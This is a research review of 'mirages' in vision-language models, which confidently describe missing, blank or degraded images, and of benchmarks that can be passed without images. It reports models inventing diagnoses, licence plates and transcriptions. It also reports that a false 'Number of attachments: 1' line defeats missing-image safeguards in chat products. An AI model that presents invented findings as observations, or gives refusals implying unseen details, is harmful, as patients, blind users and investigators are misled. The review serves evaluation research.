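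*Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) supports the claim that noise leads to more invented content. It damaged images from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, in several ways and gave them to a LLaVA-1.5 model trained to hallucinate less. Randomly removing 30% or 60% of the image patches also increased invented content. Cropping or slightly rotating the images did less harm, presumably because most objects remain recognisable.

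Hallucination may increase gradually as an image gets noisier. *HalLoc* (2025) added noise to the parts of a picture that contained correctly described objects, then used a detector to estimate how likely each word of the description was to be a hallucination. The estimate rose steadily with the noise. This evidence is indirect, because the test measured the detector's response to a noisy picture, not what a VLM would write about it.

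It is less certain that models tend to invent familiar objects. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes this, arguing that noise makes a model overlook parts of the image at random. In its example, LLaVA-1.5 counted four uncut fruits in the original picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased. A prior for familiar scenes should not make a model miss fruit, especially when the question presupposes that there is some. However, this is only one picture, and a model might both overlook real objects and add common ones.

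*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) raises a broader objection. It found that the shift used in contrastive decoding carries no information, at any layer of the network, about whether a question involves a hallucination. If damaging the image mainly exposed the prior, the shift should differ for answers the prior caused.

If MedGemma had fallen back on common diagnoses, it should have called the black frames moles, which are far more common than actinic keratosis. When Hao and Floresca changed the order of the options, the model hardly ever kept either its original letter or its original diagnosis. At the noise level where they measured the mirage rate for radiology images, all 22 wrong answers were "No" where "Yes" was correct. These errors may not simply reflect a tendency to miss findings, because the order of the options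 also affected the model's answers on 120 clear radiology questions. It answered "No" 66% of the time in the original order and "Yes" 78% of the time in the reverse order.

So Leng and colleagues were probably right that noise weakens the image's influence on the answer. In an open description, the model may well report a familiar object instead, but in a multiple-choice test its answer may be little more than a bias triggered by the list of options.

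### Text that no one can read

Reading text depends on fine detail, and models have an unusually strong prior for text because most words are predictable from their neighbours. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) shows how much models rely on this prior. The models it tested could read real words in photographs but failed when the researchers replaced the words with meaningless strings of letters, which a model relying only on letter shapes would also have read.

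This habit is useful for a smudged word in a modern document, but *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how VLMs transcribe old Uruguayan documents, argues that it can become a liability when historical documents are badly degraded. The usual measure of such transcriptions, the character error rate (CER), barely rises when a model invents something plausible. If a page has 2,000 characters and the model turns the year 1868 into 1863, the error rate is 0.05%. A garbled word would raise the rate more, but a reader would spot it immediately.

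*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced KIE-HVQA, a test with 400 questions about damaged identity cards, receipts and similar documents. A model should copy clear characters and leave a space for each unrecognisable one. If a character is partly hidden but a person could still recognise it, the model should copy it and mark it as damaged.

One example is the word "Beautiful" with the "e" partly covered and the "ti" completely hidden. The correct transcription under the rule is "Beau", a gap, and "ful". The rule makes sense for an identity number or a dose on a prescription because, unlike in this word, the surrounding characters give little indication of what is missing. A model that fills gaps in words will probably fill them in numbers too, and a reader couldn't spot a wrong digit just by looking at it.

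He and colleagues score each transcription by its similarity to the correct one:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed ÷ length of the longer text)

On average, GPT-4o scored 30.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained on the task scored 58.1%. They describe its lead over GPT-4o as a gain of about 28 points in "hallucination-free accuracy", but that figure is the difference between the two models' average similarity scores, not the share of answers without invented text.

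Oddly, GPT-4o did worse on clear characters (22.8%) than on damaged ones (36.1%), although it came close to the trained model on a standard test of text reading. It probably lost marks because it didn't sort the characters into clear and damaged ones as the test required, rather than because it misread most of the clear ones. Models also helped to decide which characters were still visible, so the labels may contain their mistakes. KIE-HVQA is good evidence that general models of that period didn't separate what they could read from what they couldn't in the required way, but it doesn't show how often they invented characters. All three commercial models now have much newer successors.

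A licence plate shows why small doubts about single characters matter. Suppose a model reads each of seven blurred characters correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are independent. The probability that the whole plate is right is

0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. On average, the model still gets about five of the seven characters right, so a wrong plate is often a near miss, and may belong to another car. For the whole plate to be right 95% of the time, the model would have to read each character correctly 99.3% of the time.

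Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because blur usually affects the whole plate. Some plates will then be read entirely correctly and others mostly wrong. This raises the share of plates read perfectly above 8%, though it can't exceed 70% if the accuracy on each character stays the same. If the output is always seven confident characters, the reader can't tell the correct readings from the wrong ones, whether or not the errors are independent.

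Some systems require a complete answer even when part of the image is unreadable. *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (2025) gives its VLM several images of the same plate and tells it to "predict at least six characters" and return only the predicted plate in a fixed format. The model has no symbol for an unreadable character and no way to decline. A plate with two characters missing would still help an investigator narrow the search, but a complete, wrong plate could point to an innocent driver.

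The same system selects frames by image quality when it reads plates, but not when it identifies a car's make and model, because blur and partial obstruction affect that task less. If a system reports "a silver hatchback" and a seven-character plate from the same blurred video, the plate may therefore deserve much less trust than the description of the car.

*LP-LLM* (2026) generates a plate's characters directly from the degraded image, without restoring it first. Its developers report clearly better results on real blurred plates than from systems that restore and then read. This approach may well reduce the number of errors, but those that remain are likely to be valid-looking plates. A language model can learn the format, such as letters followed by digits, but it has little basis for predicting an arbitrary plate number.

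### Photographs by blind people

Most of these experiments use artificially degraded images. Researchers can control the damage precisely, but Hao and Floresca warn that synthetic noise and blur may not match the image problems that occur in clinics. Outside the laboratory, a picture may be dark, tilted and out of focus at once, or sharp but with the relevant object outside the frame.

VizWiz is a collection of photographs that blind people took, with the questions they asked about them, some of which can't be answered from the photograph. A blind person who photographs a food packet to find out what is in it may not know that the label is out of focus or faces the other way. Unlike a sighted user, they can't compare the model's answer with the picture, so they depend on the model to report that the photograph is unusable and that they need to take another. An invented ingredient list could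 be dangerous to someone with an allergy.

Models' overall scores on VizWiz don't show how often they decline to answer questions about unusable photographs. *NoiseBoost* (2024) lists 54.3% for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters and 56.6% with 13 billion, both old models by now. Such a score combines reading usable photographs with declining unusable ones. Suppose a quarter of the questions were unanswerable. A model that never declined but got 60% of the other questions right would score about 45%, and so would a model that declined every unanswerable question but got only 27% of the others right. The second model would be far less likely to mislead someone whose photograph was unusable, but much less useful to someone whose photograph was fine.

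The same problem makes improvements hard to interpret. NoiseBoost is a training method that adds noise to the image vectors inside the model. In one experiment that used 30% of the labelled data and treated the rest as unlabelled, the VizWiz score rose from 44.1% to 54.9%. On GQA, another test of questions about images, the score rose only from 60.3% to 62.5%. The model may have become better at reading poor photographs, or it may have learned to decline more of them. To tell which, researchers would need to report separately how often it declined answerable and unanswerable questions.

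## How the question alone can supply an answer

Early visual question answering datasets showed that the answer to a question can sometimes be guessed from the question alone. When a benchmark contains such questions, a high score is weaker evidence that a model used the images. If the training data also contains them, training does less to teach the model to use the images.

### What the training loss rewards

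Ahmed and colleagues argue that mirages follow from the way VLMs are trained. In ordinary training, a model receives an image V, a question Q and the correct answer A. It computes a probability for every possible answer, and its loss on that example is

loss = −log₂ p(A | Q, V)

The loss is zero if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1, and one bit if the probability was ½. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the examples.

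The average loss can't reach zero if some answers remain uncertain even with the image. It reaches its minimum only when the model gives each answer the probability with which it actually occurs for that image and question. That minimum is H(A | Q, V), the entropy (remaining uncertainty) of the answer once the question and image are known.

A model that ignores the image can use only the question. Its best strategy is to give each answer the frequency with which it occurs for that question across all images, and its average loss is then H(A | Q). The difference between the two losses is

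H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known, and it is all that a model loses by ignoring the images.

Suppose a training set asks the same yes-or-no question about many X-rays, the answer is "yes" for 90% of them, and the image always settles it. A model that reads the images perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores them does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 every time. It then loses 0.152 bits whenever the answer is "yes" and 3.322 bits whenever it is "no", which averages

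0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits

If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the answer would carry a full bit of information on average. When 90% of the correct answers are "yes", always answering "yes" scores 90%, so the image can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 50 for an even split.

The gap is an average, so it can be small even if some questions can't be answered without the image. If the text determines the answers to 19 out of 20 questions, and the twentieth is a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely without the image and certain with it, the average gap is 0.05 bits.

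Ahmed and colleagues prove this result exactly, but for an idealised model that can represent any set of probabilities and is judged on the whole population of examples, not a finite sample. They acknowledge that the proof shows only that the loss can't rule out a model that ignores images, not that training will produce one. To explain why training might produce one, they hypothesise that the language model can answer many questions from the start, because it learned a great deal from text before developers connected it to an image encoder. This would leave little error for the image side to learn from.

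That is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. The paper also doesn't measure the information gap on any real training set, and the theorem doesn't establish how small the gap must be before a model fails to learn from it. In the 90/10 example, a model that read the images would still have the lower loss, so enough training should favour that model.

The argument also fails to explain some of the most striking mirages. If a licence plate had seven random letters or digits, a model that ignored photographs would incur about 36 bits of loss on every plate (7 × log₂ 36). Training should therefore strongly favour reading plates, yet Gemini 3 Pro still invented a plate number when it had no photograph.

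### Filling in the likeliest image

A second claim by Ahmed and colleagues fits the licence plate example better. In the training data they consider, every image is present and belongs to its question, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does when the image is missing, blank or wrong. Two models that agree on all valid images have the same loss, even if one declines to answer for every black image and the other describes a fracture in it. This much follows from how the loss is defined.

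The model still has to produce some answer. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it behaves as if it averaged its answers over the images it would expect to accompany the question:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q), summed over all images v

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability the model implicitly gives to image v after reading question q. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the sum is close to the answer for that image. A model asked what colour a banana is would then answer as if it had been shown a yellow one.

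This step is an assumption, and so is the idea that one likely image dominates. If one did, a model should give much the same answer each time it gets the same question. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, and got a range of diagnoses that skewed towards disease. That range fits an average over many possible images better than a single filled-in image.

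A model may also answer without filling in an image. If its expectations about images match reality and it reads real images correctly, the sum above equals p(a | q), the language prior. Suppose 85% of photographed bananas are yellow. A model that fills in an image of a banana and reports its colour will answer "yellow" 85% of the time, and so will a model that has only learned how often "yellow" follows such a question. Counting answers can't show which route a model took. *Mirage Probes* lists both as possible sources of a mirage.

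The claim that training never covered such inputs also can't be strictly true of every released assistant. GPT-4o declined to answer when given a blank placeholder, and Qwen3-VL-8B rarely gave a definite answer about a black frame. Their developers may have included training examples with missing or empty images, or general training in admitting ignorance may have carried over.

In one experiment, ordinary training made a model almost stop declining to answer questions about blank and wrong images. Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B extra training on questions with valid images only, as a comparison for a method that adds invalid ones. Its accuracy on valid images, the usual measure of improvement, rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. Its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%, and on black frames alone it reached 100%.

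The training answers were very short, typically three tokens, so the model may simply have learned to reply in a few words and stopped refusing as a side effect. The experiment also used only one model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on good images alone will teach a model to notice missing evidence.

### Benchmark scores without the images

To measure how much benchmark questions give away, Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with the images or video frames and without them. Three of the benchmarks were medical and three were general. For each model and benchmark they computed

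mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

A model that gets 45% without the images and 60% with them has a mirage score of 75%. On average, the models scored between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

A model with a high mirage score may still use images when it has them, just as a doctor who can guess many diagnoses from the case histories might still look carefully at every scan. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the benchmarks often can't show whether a model got its answers from the images or from the text alone.

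Some correct answers also come from luck. In this test, VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, and guessing at random would get about half of them right. A model that scored 70% with the images could therefore have a mirage score of 71% by guessing without them.

Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the images exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. That would put every mirage score above 50%, but other figures in their paper give some slightly lower scores. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly (32.1%) without the images and scored 68.8% with them, which gives a mirage score of 47%. The corresponding score on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, is 49%.

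For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same counts give between 63% and 75%, closer to the reported averages. The counts may come from separate runs with different prompts. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, perhaps because its training data included the benchmark's questions or their usual patterns. The prompts for the mirage scores all named the benchmark, so a user's own questions may well reveal less about the answers.

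Ahmed and colleagues recorded accuracy as well as refusals when they removed the images from ten test sets. The table gives the average over their five models for eight of the sets, in percent, with mirage scores calculated from the rounded averages.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correct without images | Correct with images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 9 | 84 | 11 |
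| DocVQA | Documents | 12 | 89 | 13 |
| InfoVQA | Infographics | 34 | 88 | 39 |
| VQA-RAD | Chest X-rays | 31 | 67 | 46 |
| PathVQA | Pathology images | 28 | 46 | 61 |
| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61 | 74 | 82 |
| MicroVQA | Microscope images | 57 | 60 | 95 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Medical exam cases | 41 | 43 | 95 |

The scores depend heavily on what the questions ask for. A model can't work out the total on an invoice from general knowledge, but it can often pick the most sensible of five hypotheses about a cell that way. The VQA-RAD questions used here and the ReXVQA questions are all about chest X-rays, but nearly half of the VQA-RAD questions are open-ended, while ReXVQA is entirely multiple choice.

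The two scores of 95% need careful interpretation, because a model that can't work out the answer even with the image gains nothing from having it. Its mirage score approaches 100% whether or not the question depends on the image. These five models averaged only 43% on MedXpertQA-MM with the images, perhaps because most of them had to keep their replies short. By comparison, GPT-5.1 got 65.5% with the images in the test by Asadi and colleagues.

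Across the ten sets, the models answered without mentioning the missing image more often where the image added less accuracy (r = −0.87). Predictable answers may encourage these mirages, but question format may explain the pattern just as well, because the sets with predictable answers were mostly multiple choice. When Ahmed and colleagues looked at multiple-choice and open-ended questions separately, the correlation almost disappeared in both groups (−0.07 and −0.05).

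The wording of some questions reveals the answer. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) points out that VQA-RAD and SLAKE, another set of questions about medical scans, include questions such as "Which organ is part of the urinary system?", which anyone who knows some anatomy can answer without a scan. The developers of RadImageNet-VQA wrote new questions to avoid such clues, and the medical model Lingshu-7B got only 9.4% of the open-ended ones right without images. It tended to name common body regions such as the abdomen and chest, which are often right because the dataset contains many scans of them.

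The mix of correct answers can help a model guess as much as the wording does. Lotfinia and colleagues gave 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model that can't take images. It scored 55.3%, ahead of two models that received the X-rays, LLaVA-Med-7B at 47.9% and Mistral-Small-4-119B at 46.6%. On 452 of the questions, where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4-26B, the best of the vision-language models. MedGemma answered "Yes" to almost every question about whether a finding was present, and a program that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100% on those 452.

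On 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, the text model's accuracy fell to 46.4%, below the 53.6% from always answering "No". Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure. On the questions they class as needing the image, Gemma scored 63.4% and the text model 53.0%. The X-rays clearly helped Gemma, but by much less than a reader might assume from its overall accuracy of 68.8%.

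### A text-only model that led a chest X-ray benchmark

Training on a benchmark's own questions can make the advantage from text much larger. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' written reports, without using the X-rays. MedGemma, the best of eight models, scored 83.2%. On 200 randomly chosen cases it scored 83.8%, compared with 77.3% for the best of three radiology residents, and the paper presents this as a milestone at which AI exceeded human experts.

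Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, with all the images removed. On held-out test questions, it outscored every frontier VLM in their comparison and beat the human readers by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described findings on X-rays it couldn't have received. Qwen released the underlying model about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

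The comparison was uneven because the text model was trained on the benchmark's own training questions and its competitors were not. Measuring what the images contribute would require training a VLM on the same 100,000 questions with the X-rays included, and that model might well have scored highest. The human readers had no comparable practice with the test's patterns either, and they were residents still training in radiology.

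Nobody has isolated which patterns the text model learned. Over a third of the questions ask about findings that are absent, and written reports tend to rule out the same few conditions, so the correct options may be fairly predictable. GPT-4o also wrote three wrong options for each question, and these may differ from the correct one in length or detail. Pal and colleagues checked the questions for format, medical content and near-duplicates, and radiologists reviewed samples, but a question can pass all of these checks and still be answerable without the image.

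Models could exploit much of this leak from the text without special training. The five general models tested by Ahmed and colleagues averaged 61% accuracy on ReXVQA without images, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* noted that the study by Asadi and colleagues had not yet been peer reviewed. The text model never receives an X-ray, so its success shows that a model can reach a top rank on ReXVQA without reading X-rays. This also weakens the claim that MedGemma's win over the residents showed greater skill at radiology.

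### Removing the questions a model can answer blind

One remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer without the images from existing benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure for this called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. B-Clean then removes each question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional extra step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then discards any remaining questions that this model can answer.

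B-Clean was applied, without its optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Without the images, the models answered 456, 468 and 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly, respectively. Removing every question that at least one model got right left 240 questions, or 23%. GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark with images to 15.4% on the remaining questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 63.5% to 22.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%.

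The drop was much smaller on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects. B-Clean removed a similar share of its questions, but GPT-5.1 fell only from 76.0% to 67.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 68%. So models can sometimes use the image to answer a question even if some model can answer it without the image.

It would be a mistake to read 15.4% as GPT-5.1's true ability to interpret microscope images. B-Clean selects questions using the same models that it then tests, and some of the answers that lead to a question's removal are lucky guesses. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one of them would be right on

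1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the questions. B-Clean would then remove almost half of a benchmark on which no question gave anything away.

Ahmed and colleagues checked this rule with their own five models. It flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions and 86.2% of yes-or-no questions, compared with the 69.9% and 96.9% that independent random guessing would flag. The observed shares can be lower because models sometimes decline to answer and tend to make the same mistakes. For these formats, the number of flagged questions is therefore a poor measure of how many were answerable from the text. The rule also flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, a more informative figure because random guessing has almost no chance of success there.

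The larger distortion comes from keeping only the questions that every model answered wrongly without the images. Removing questions at random wouldn't lower anyone's score, but this selection can. Suppose a benchmark asks about the colour of 100 bananas, 90 yellow and 10 green. Models without the images answer "yellow" every time, so B-Clean keeps only the ten green ones. A model that looks at the photographs but sensibly leans towards yellow when they are dark would do well on the full set and badly on those ten. A model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would score zero. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from choosing at random among five options.

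B-Clean can also remove questions that the image helped a model answer. GPT-5.1 got about 641 MicroVQA questions right with the images and 456 without them, a net gain of 185. Only 37 of its correct answers with the images were on questions that B-Clean kept. The remaining 148 of that gain came from questions that GPT-5.1 couldn't answer without the images but another model could, so B-Clean removed them.

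Asadi and colleagues warn that the new scores are not absolute measures and apply only to the models used in the cleaning. They put more weight on comparisons, and report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places and ended up one or two points apart on about 430 to 510 questions, a gap that chance could easily produce. The narrowing of the gap on MMMU-Pro is more convincing, since GPT-5.1 had led by eight points before the cleaning.

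Other researchers use filters that depend less on a single lucky guess:

- *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question only if the average score of several models without the image is at least two thirds.
- *Seeing is Believing: Benchmarking and Mitigating the Interference of Language Priors on Visual Perception in MLLMs* (2026), a different work from the similarly titled study of damaged documents, looks at the probabilities behind a correct blind answer. If no option reaches 65%, it treats the answer as luck. In one example, a small model chose the right date for the spring equinox while giving all four options between 21% and 28%.
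- *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which concerns legal questions without images, hides the question and shows a model only the four options, in eight random orders. It rejects a question if the model picks the right option at least five times, which would happen by luck only 2.7% of the time. It also reports results only for models that took no part in the selection.

Repeating trials and using separate models for selection would both improve B-Clean, but neither would remove the bias towards unusual answers, because a question is always easier to guess when its typical answer is correct.

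### Answering and guessing

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested whether this finds as many such questions as leaving the image out without saying so. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro twice, both times without images. In one run they didn't mention the omission. In the other they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess from what it knew and explain its choice in writing.

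GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with the instruction in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five, and the same in two. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the instruction made no difference, so the effect is probably real, at least for this model.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two modes of answering. When told to guess, it relies cautiously on what the text openly provides. If it isn't told that the image is missing, it acts as if it had one, constructs a plausible scene, and in doing so picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the answers and did not examine the model's internals.

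There are simpler explanations for the drop. Besides telling the model that the image was missing, the added sentences asked for a written reason, which can change an answer by itself. They also conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer "based on the provided image". Part of the drop could come from confusion, or from replies that hedged and never chose an option.

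Memorization is another possible explanation. If GPT-5.1's training data included some of these questions, a prompt closer to their original form might help the model recall the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's improvement when the prompt named the benchmark also suggests memorization, and it can be explained without assuming that the model imagined a picture.

The model may also have interpreted the two tasks differently. It might choose the diagnosis most common among patients when asked to guess from its knowledge, but the one an examiner would be most likely to illustrate when asked an ordinary exam question. The second approach would score better on an exam, and only the model's interpretation of the question would have to differ.

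Separating these explanations would take a few more prompts. One could mention the missing image without asking for a reason, and another could ask for a reason without mentioning the image. If accuracy fell only when the prompt mentioned the missing image, the two-mode explanation would be more convincing, although a model that simply answered more cautiously would show the same pattern. Repeating the test on other models would also help.

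Whatever the cause, benchmark builders who screen questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that the same model can answer when it isn't told the image is missing.

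## How the wording of the question changes the answer

GPT-5.1 got fewer answers right when the prompt included two extra sentences instructing it to guess, although it had no image either way. Wording also matters when the model receives a blank image. If you send a black frame and ask "Is there a car?", the model can answer "No", which is at least true of the file. If you ask "What colour is the car?", the model has to reject the question to avoid inventing something, because any colour it names would describe a car that isn't there.

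The second question has a *presupposition*, something that must be true for the question to have an answer. "The car is red" and "the car isn't red" both imply that there is a car, so choosing between colours never leads the model to say there is no car.

Wording can affect whether the model declines, and it can affect what the model invents when it doesn't. For any invented finding,

share of replies with the finding = share of replies that commit × share of those that contain the finding

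Suppose a model is sent black frames described as skin photographs. It gives a diagnosis for 60% of them, and a tenth of those diagnoses are melanoma, so it invents a melanoma for 6% of the frames. If a change in the prompt's wording leads the model to diagnose 95% of the frames, the melanoma rate rises to 9.5%, even if the mix of diagnoses stays the same. If the change instead doubles melanoma's share of the diagnoses, the rate rises to 12%, even though the model declines as often as before.

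### Asking for a detail that isn't there

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026; a different team from Hong and Quan) tested in *Tone Matters* whether models invent more as a request becomes more insistent. They built Ghost-100, a set of 600 computer-generated images that each lack the detail the prompt asks for. In half of them, the requested writing, such as the text on a name badge, is blurred, meaningless or missing. The other half show clocks and displays with no readable time, such as a clock without hands. Each image still shows a scene, and only the requested detail is unrecoverable.

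The researchers tested each image with five prompts. At Level 1 they asked whether the name was clearly visible, yes or no. At Level 2 they asked the model to "please attempt to transcribe" the name on the badge, and at Level 3 to transcribe it accurately. At Level 4 they told the model it was required to transcribe the name, and at Level 5 they ordered it to provide the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Three open-weight models gave 3,000 replies each, and human annotators decided which replies invented a name or a time. A "Yes" at Level 1 also counted as an invention.

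All three models invented far more at Level 2 than at Level 1. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the more directive tone, but presupposition is at least as good an explanation. At Level 1 the model can answer "No", whereas every later prompt presupposes that the badge bears a name. The answer format also changes at Level 2, from yes or no to a transcription. In one published example, a model answered "No" when asked whether the name was visible, then at Level 3 read the same badge as "NATL GEOGRAPHIC".

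Levels 2 to 5 all share the presupposition, so comparing them is a better test of tone. The rates did not rise steadily across these levels. Qwen3-VL-8B invented less at Level 3 than at Level 2, Qwen2-VL-7B invented less at Level 4 than at Level 3, and MiniCPM-V 2.6 invented less at Level 5 than at Level 4. Hong and colleagues suggest that forceful language triggers refusals learned in safety training. This fits MiniCPM, whose rate fell at the strongest command, but is less convincing for the two Qwen models, whose rates fell at lower levels.

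The dips may instead come from particular words, since each level had only one wording. Level 3 includes the word "accurately", which could encourage caution. Ahmed and colleagues found that small changes in wording can have effects this large. The released Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched between answering and declining in about 10% of cases when they rewrote the question, and in about 20% when they added an instruction before or after it. Some of these switches are probably errors by the judge, which read only the replies. Even so, showing that a dip comes from tone would require several wordings per level.

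As printed in the paper, the Level 5 prompt for clocks asks for "the name on the clock or watch" instead of the time. Unless this is a misprint, half of the images had a different question at Level 5.

A refusal under pressure can also mislead. At Level 5, one model replied that the name on the badge was "not to be disclosed" because disclosing it might compromise privacy and security. The model didn't invent a name, but its reply implied that the badge showed a legible one. Hong and colleagues count any refusal as free of hallucination, whatever its reason, so their rates may overstate how well a model reports that it can't read something.

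### Nine models under pressure

In April 2026 the same group published a larger version, *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine open-weight models on 800 images. The 200 new images each lack an object one would expect, such as a microphone in front of a speaker at a podium, and the model had to answer PRESENT or ABSENT. Written rules replaced the human annotators, and under them any definite time or any answer of PRESENT counted as an invention.

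More pressure made several models invent more, but the pattern did not hold for all of them. From Level 1 to Level 5, the share of replies with invented content rose from 38.6% to 63.8% for DeepSeek-VL-7B, from 23.1% to 41.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 21.4% to 37.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% at every level. Gemma-4-E4B rose from 1.5% to a peak of 13.5% at Level 3, then fell to 0.1% at Level 5.

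The ranking of the models is less reliable than these patterns because the averages in the paper conflict. InternVL2.5-8B averages 14.4% in a table but 3.4% in the text, and DeepSeek-VL-7B averages 52.2% in a table but 61.8% in the text. Gemma's average of 2.05% is also too low to be the mean of five levels, because one of them is 13.5%.

Qwen3-VL-8B, which rarely gave a definite answer about a black frame, invented a detail here in more than a fifth of its replies even at the mildest level. The questions and scoring differ, but it showed a similar weakness with unrelated photographs.

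Several models almost never claimed that an absent object was present, at any pressure level, but they often invented names and times. At the highest pressure level, most models gave a time for nearly every unreadable clock. Presupposition could explain this difference, because "Is there a mic?" doesn't assume there is a microphone, while asking for the time on a clock assumes that the clock shows one. The results don't prove it, because the images and answer formats also differed. A cleaner test would use the same image and otherwise identical prompts to ask "Does this clock show a readable time?" and "What time does this clock show?", and allow free-form replies to both.

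For the object questions, Jiang and colleagues changed the rule for deciding as well as the tone, though they describe tone as the only thing that varies between levels. At Level 4 they told the model to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain, and at Level 5 to answer PRESENT unless it was completely certain that the object was absent. This might be a sensible rule in a security screening, where missing an object is worse than a false alarm, and a slightly unsure model that answered PRESENT would be following it correctly.

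A model told to lean towards PRESENT is still wrong to make up evidence. Asked about a microphone on the podium, one model answered ABSENT at Levels 1 and 2, PRESENT at Levels 3 and 4, and ABSENT again at Level 5, each time with a stated confidence of 95. At Level 3 it explained that a microphone was probably built into the podium, and at Level 4 it placed the microphone in the lower left corner. The instruction to lean towards PRESENT doesn't explain why the model gave that location.

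Some of the answers counted as hallucinations may be correct readings. For example, if a display accidentally showed a readable time, a model that read it correctly would be counted as hallucinating. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini check the 800 images, and 83 failed, including about a fifth of the digital displays and about a fifth of the scenes in which a person's action implies an object. The published rates include all 800 images, though GPT-4o-mini may have wrongly rejected some of the 83.

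Both studies also had GPT-4o-mini score each reply, without seeing the image, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for an elaborate invention. The scores were meant to measure how strongly a model commits to an answer separately from how often it does so. The averages don't separate the two because they include refusals. A model that always makes a tentative guess averages 3, and so does one that refuses half the time and invents elaborate details the other half.

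### Telling the model that it has an image

Developers often add a general instruction to a user's question. Asadi and colleagues repeated Phantom-0, their test with missing images, after adding an instruction that researchers commonly use to improve accuracy: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." The mirage rate rose for every model except one, and most models reached 90% to 100%, even though a model that followed the instruction literally would have had nothing to base a statement on.

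Their second addition, the line "Number of attachments: 1" at the start of the user's message, also raised the rates sharply. It had the same effect in the consumer chat products, which had otherwise detected the missing image more often. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the line disables a safeguard in those products. The line may also simply be a plausible false statement, since some software does describe attachments this way.

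The result is more relevant to practice than it looks. If a program takes the attachment count from a patient's record but fails to send the scan, the model receives a false attachment count and no scan. If the program counted the files it actually sent, the scan would still be missing, but the count would at least be correct.

Neither addition describes a fracture or a tumour, so they probably mainly affect how often the model declines. The wording of a medical request can also influence what the model invents. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing images and found that its answers skewed towards disease. Every prompt included the false attachment count and ended by asking for a "final diagnosis". Although "normal" was one of the most common replies, it is an odd answer to a request for a diagnosis, so the prompt may have caused some of the skew. Asking the model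 to describe the image, without mentioning a diagnosis, would show how much.

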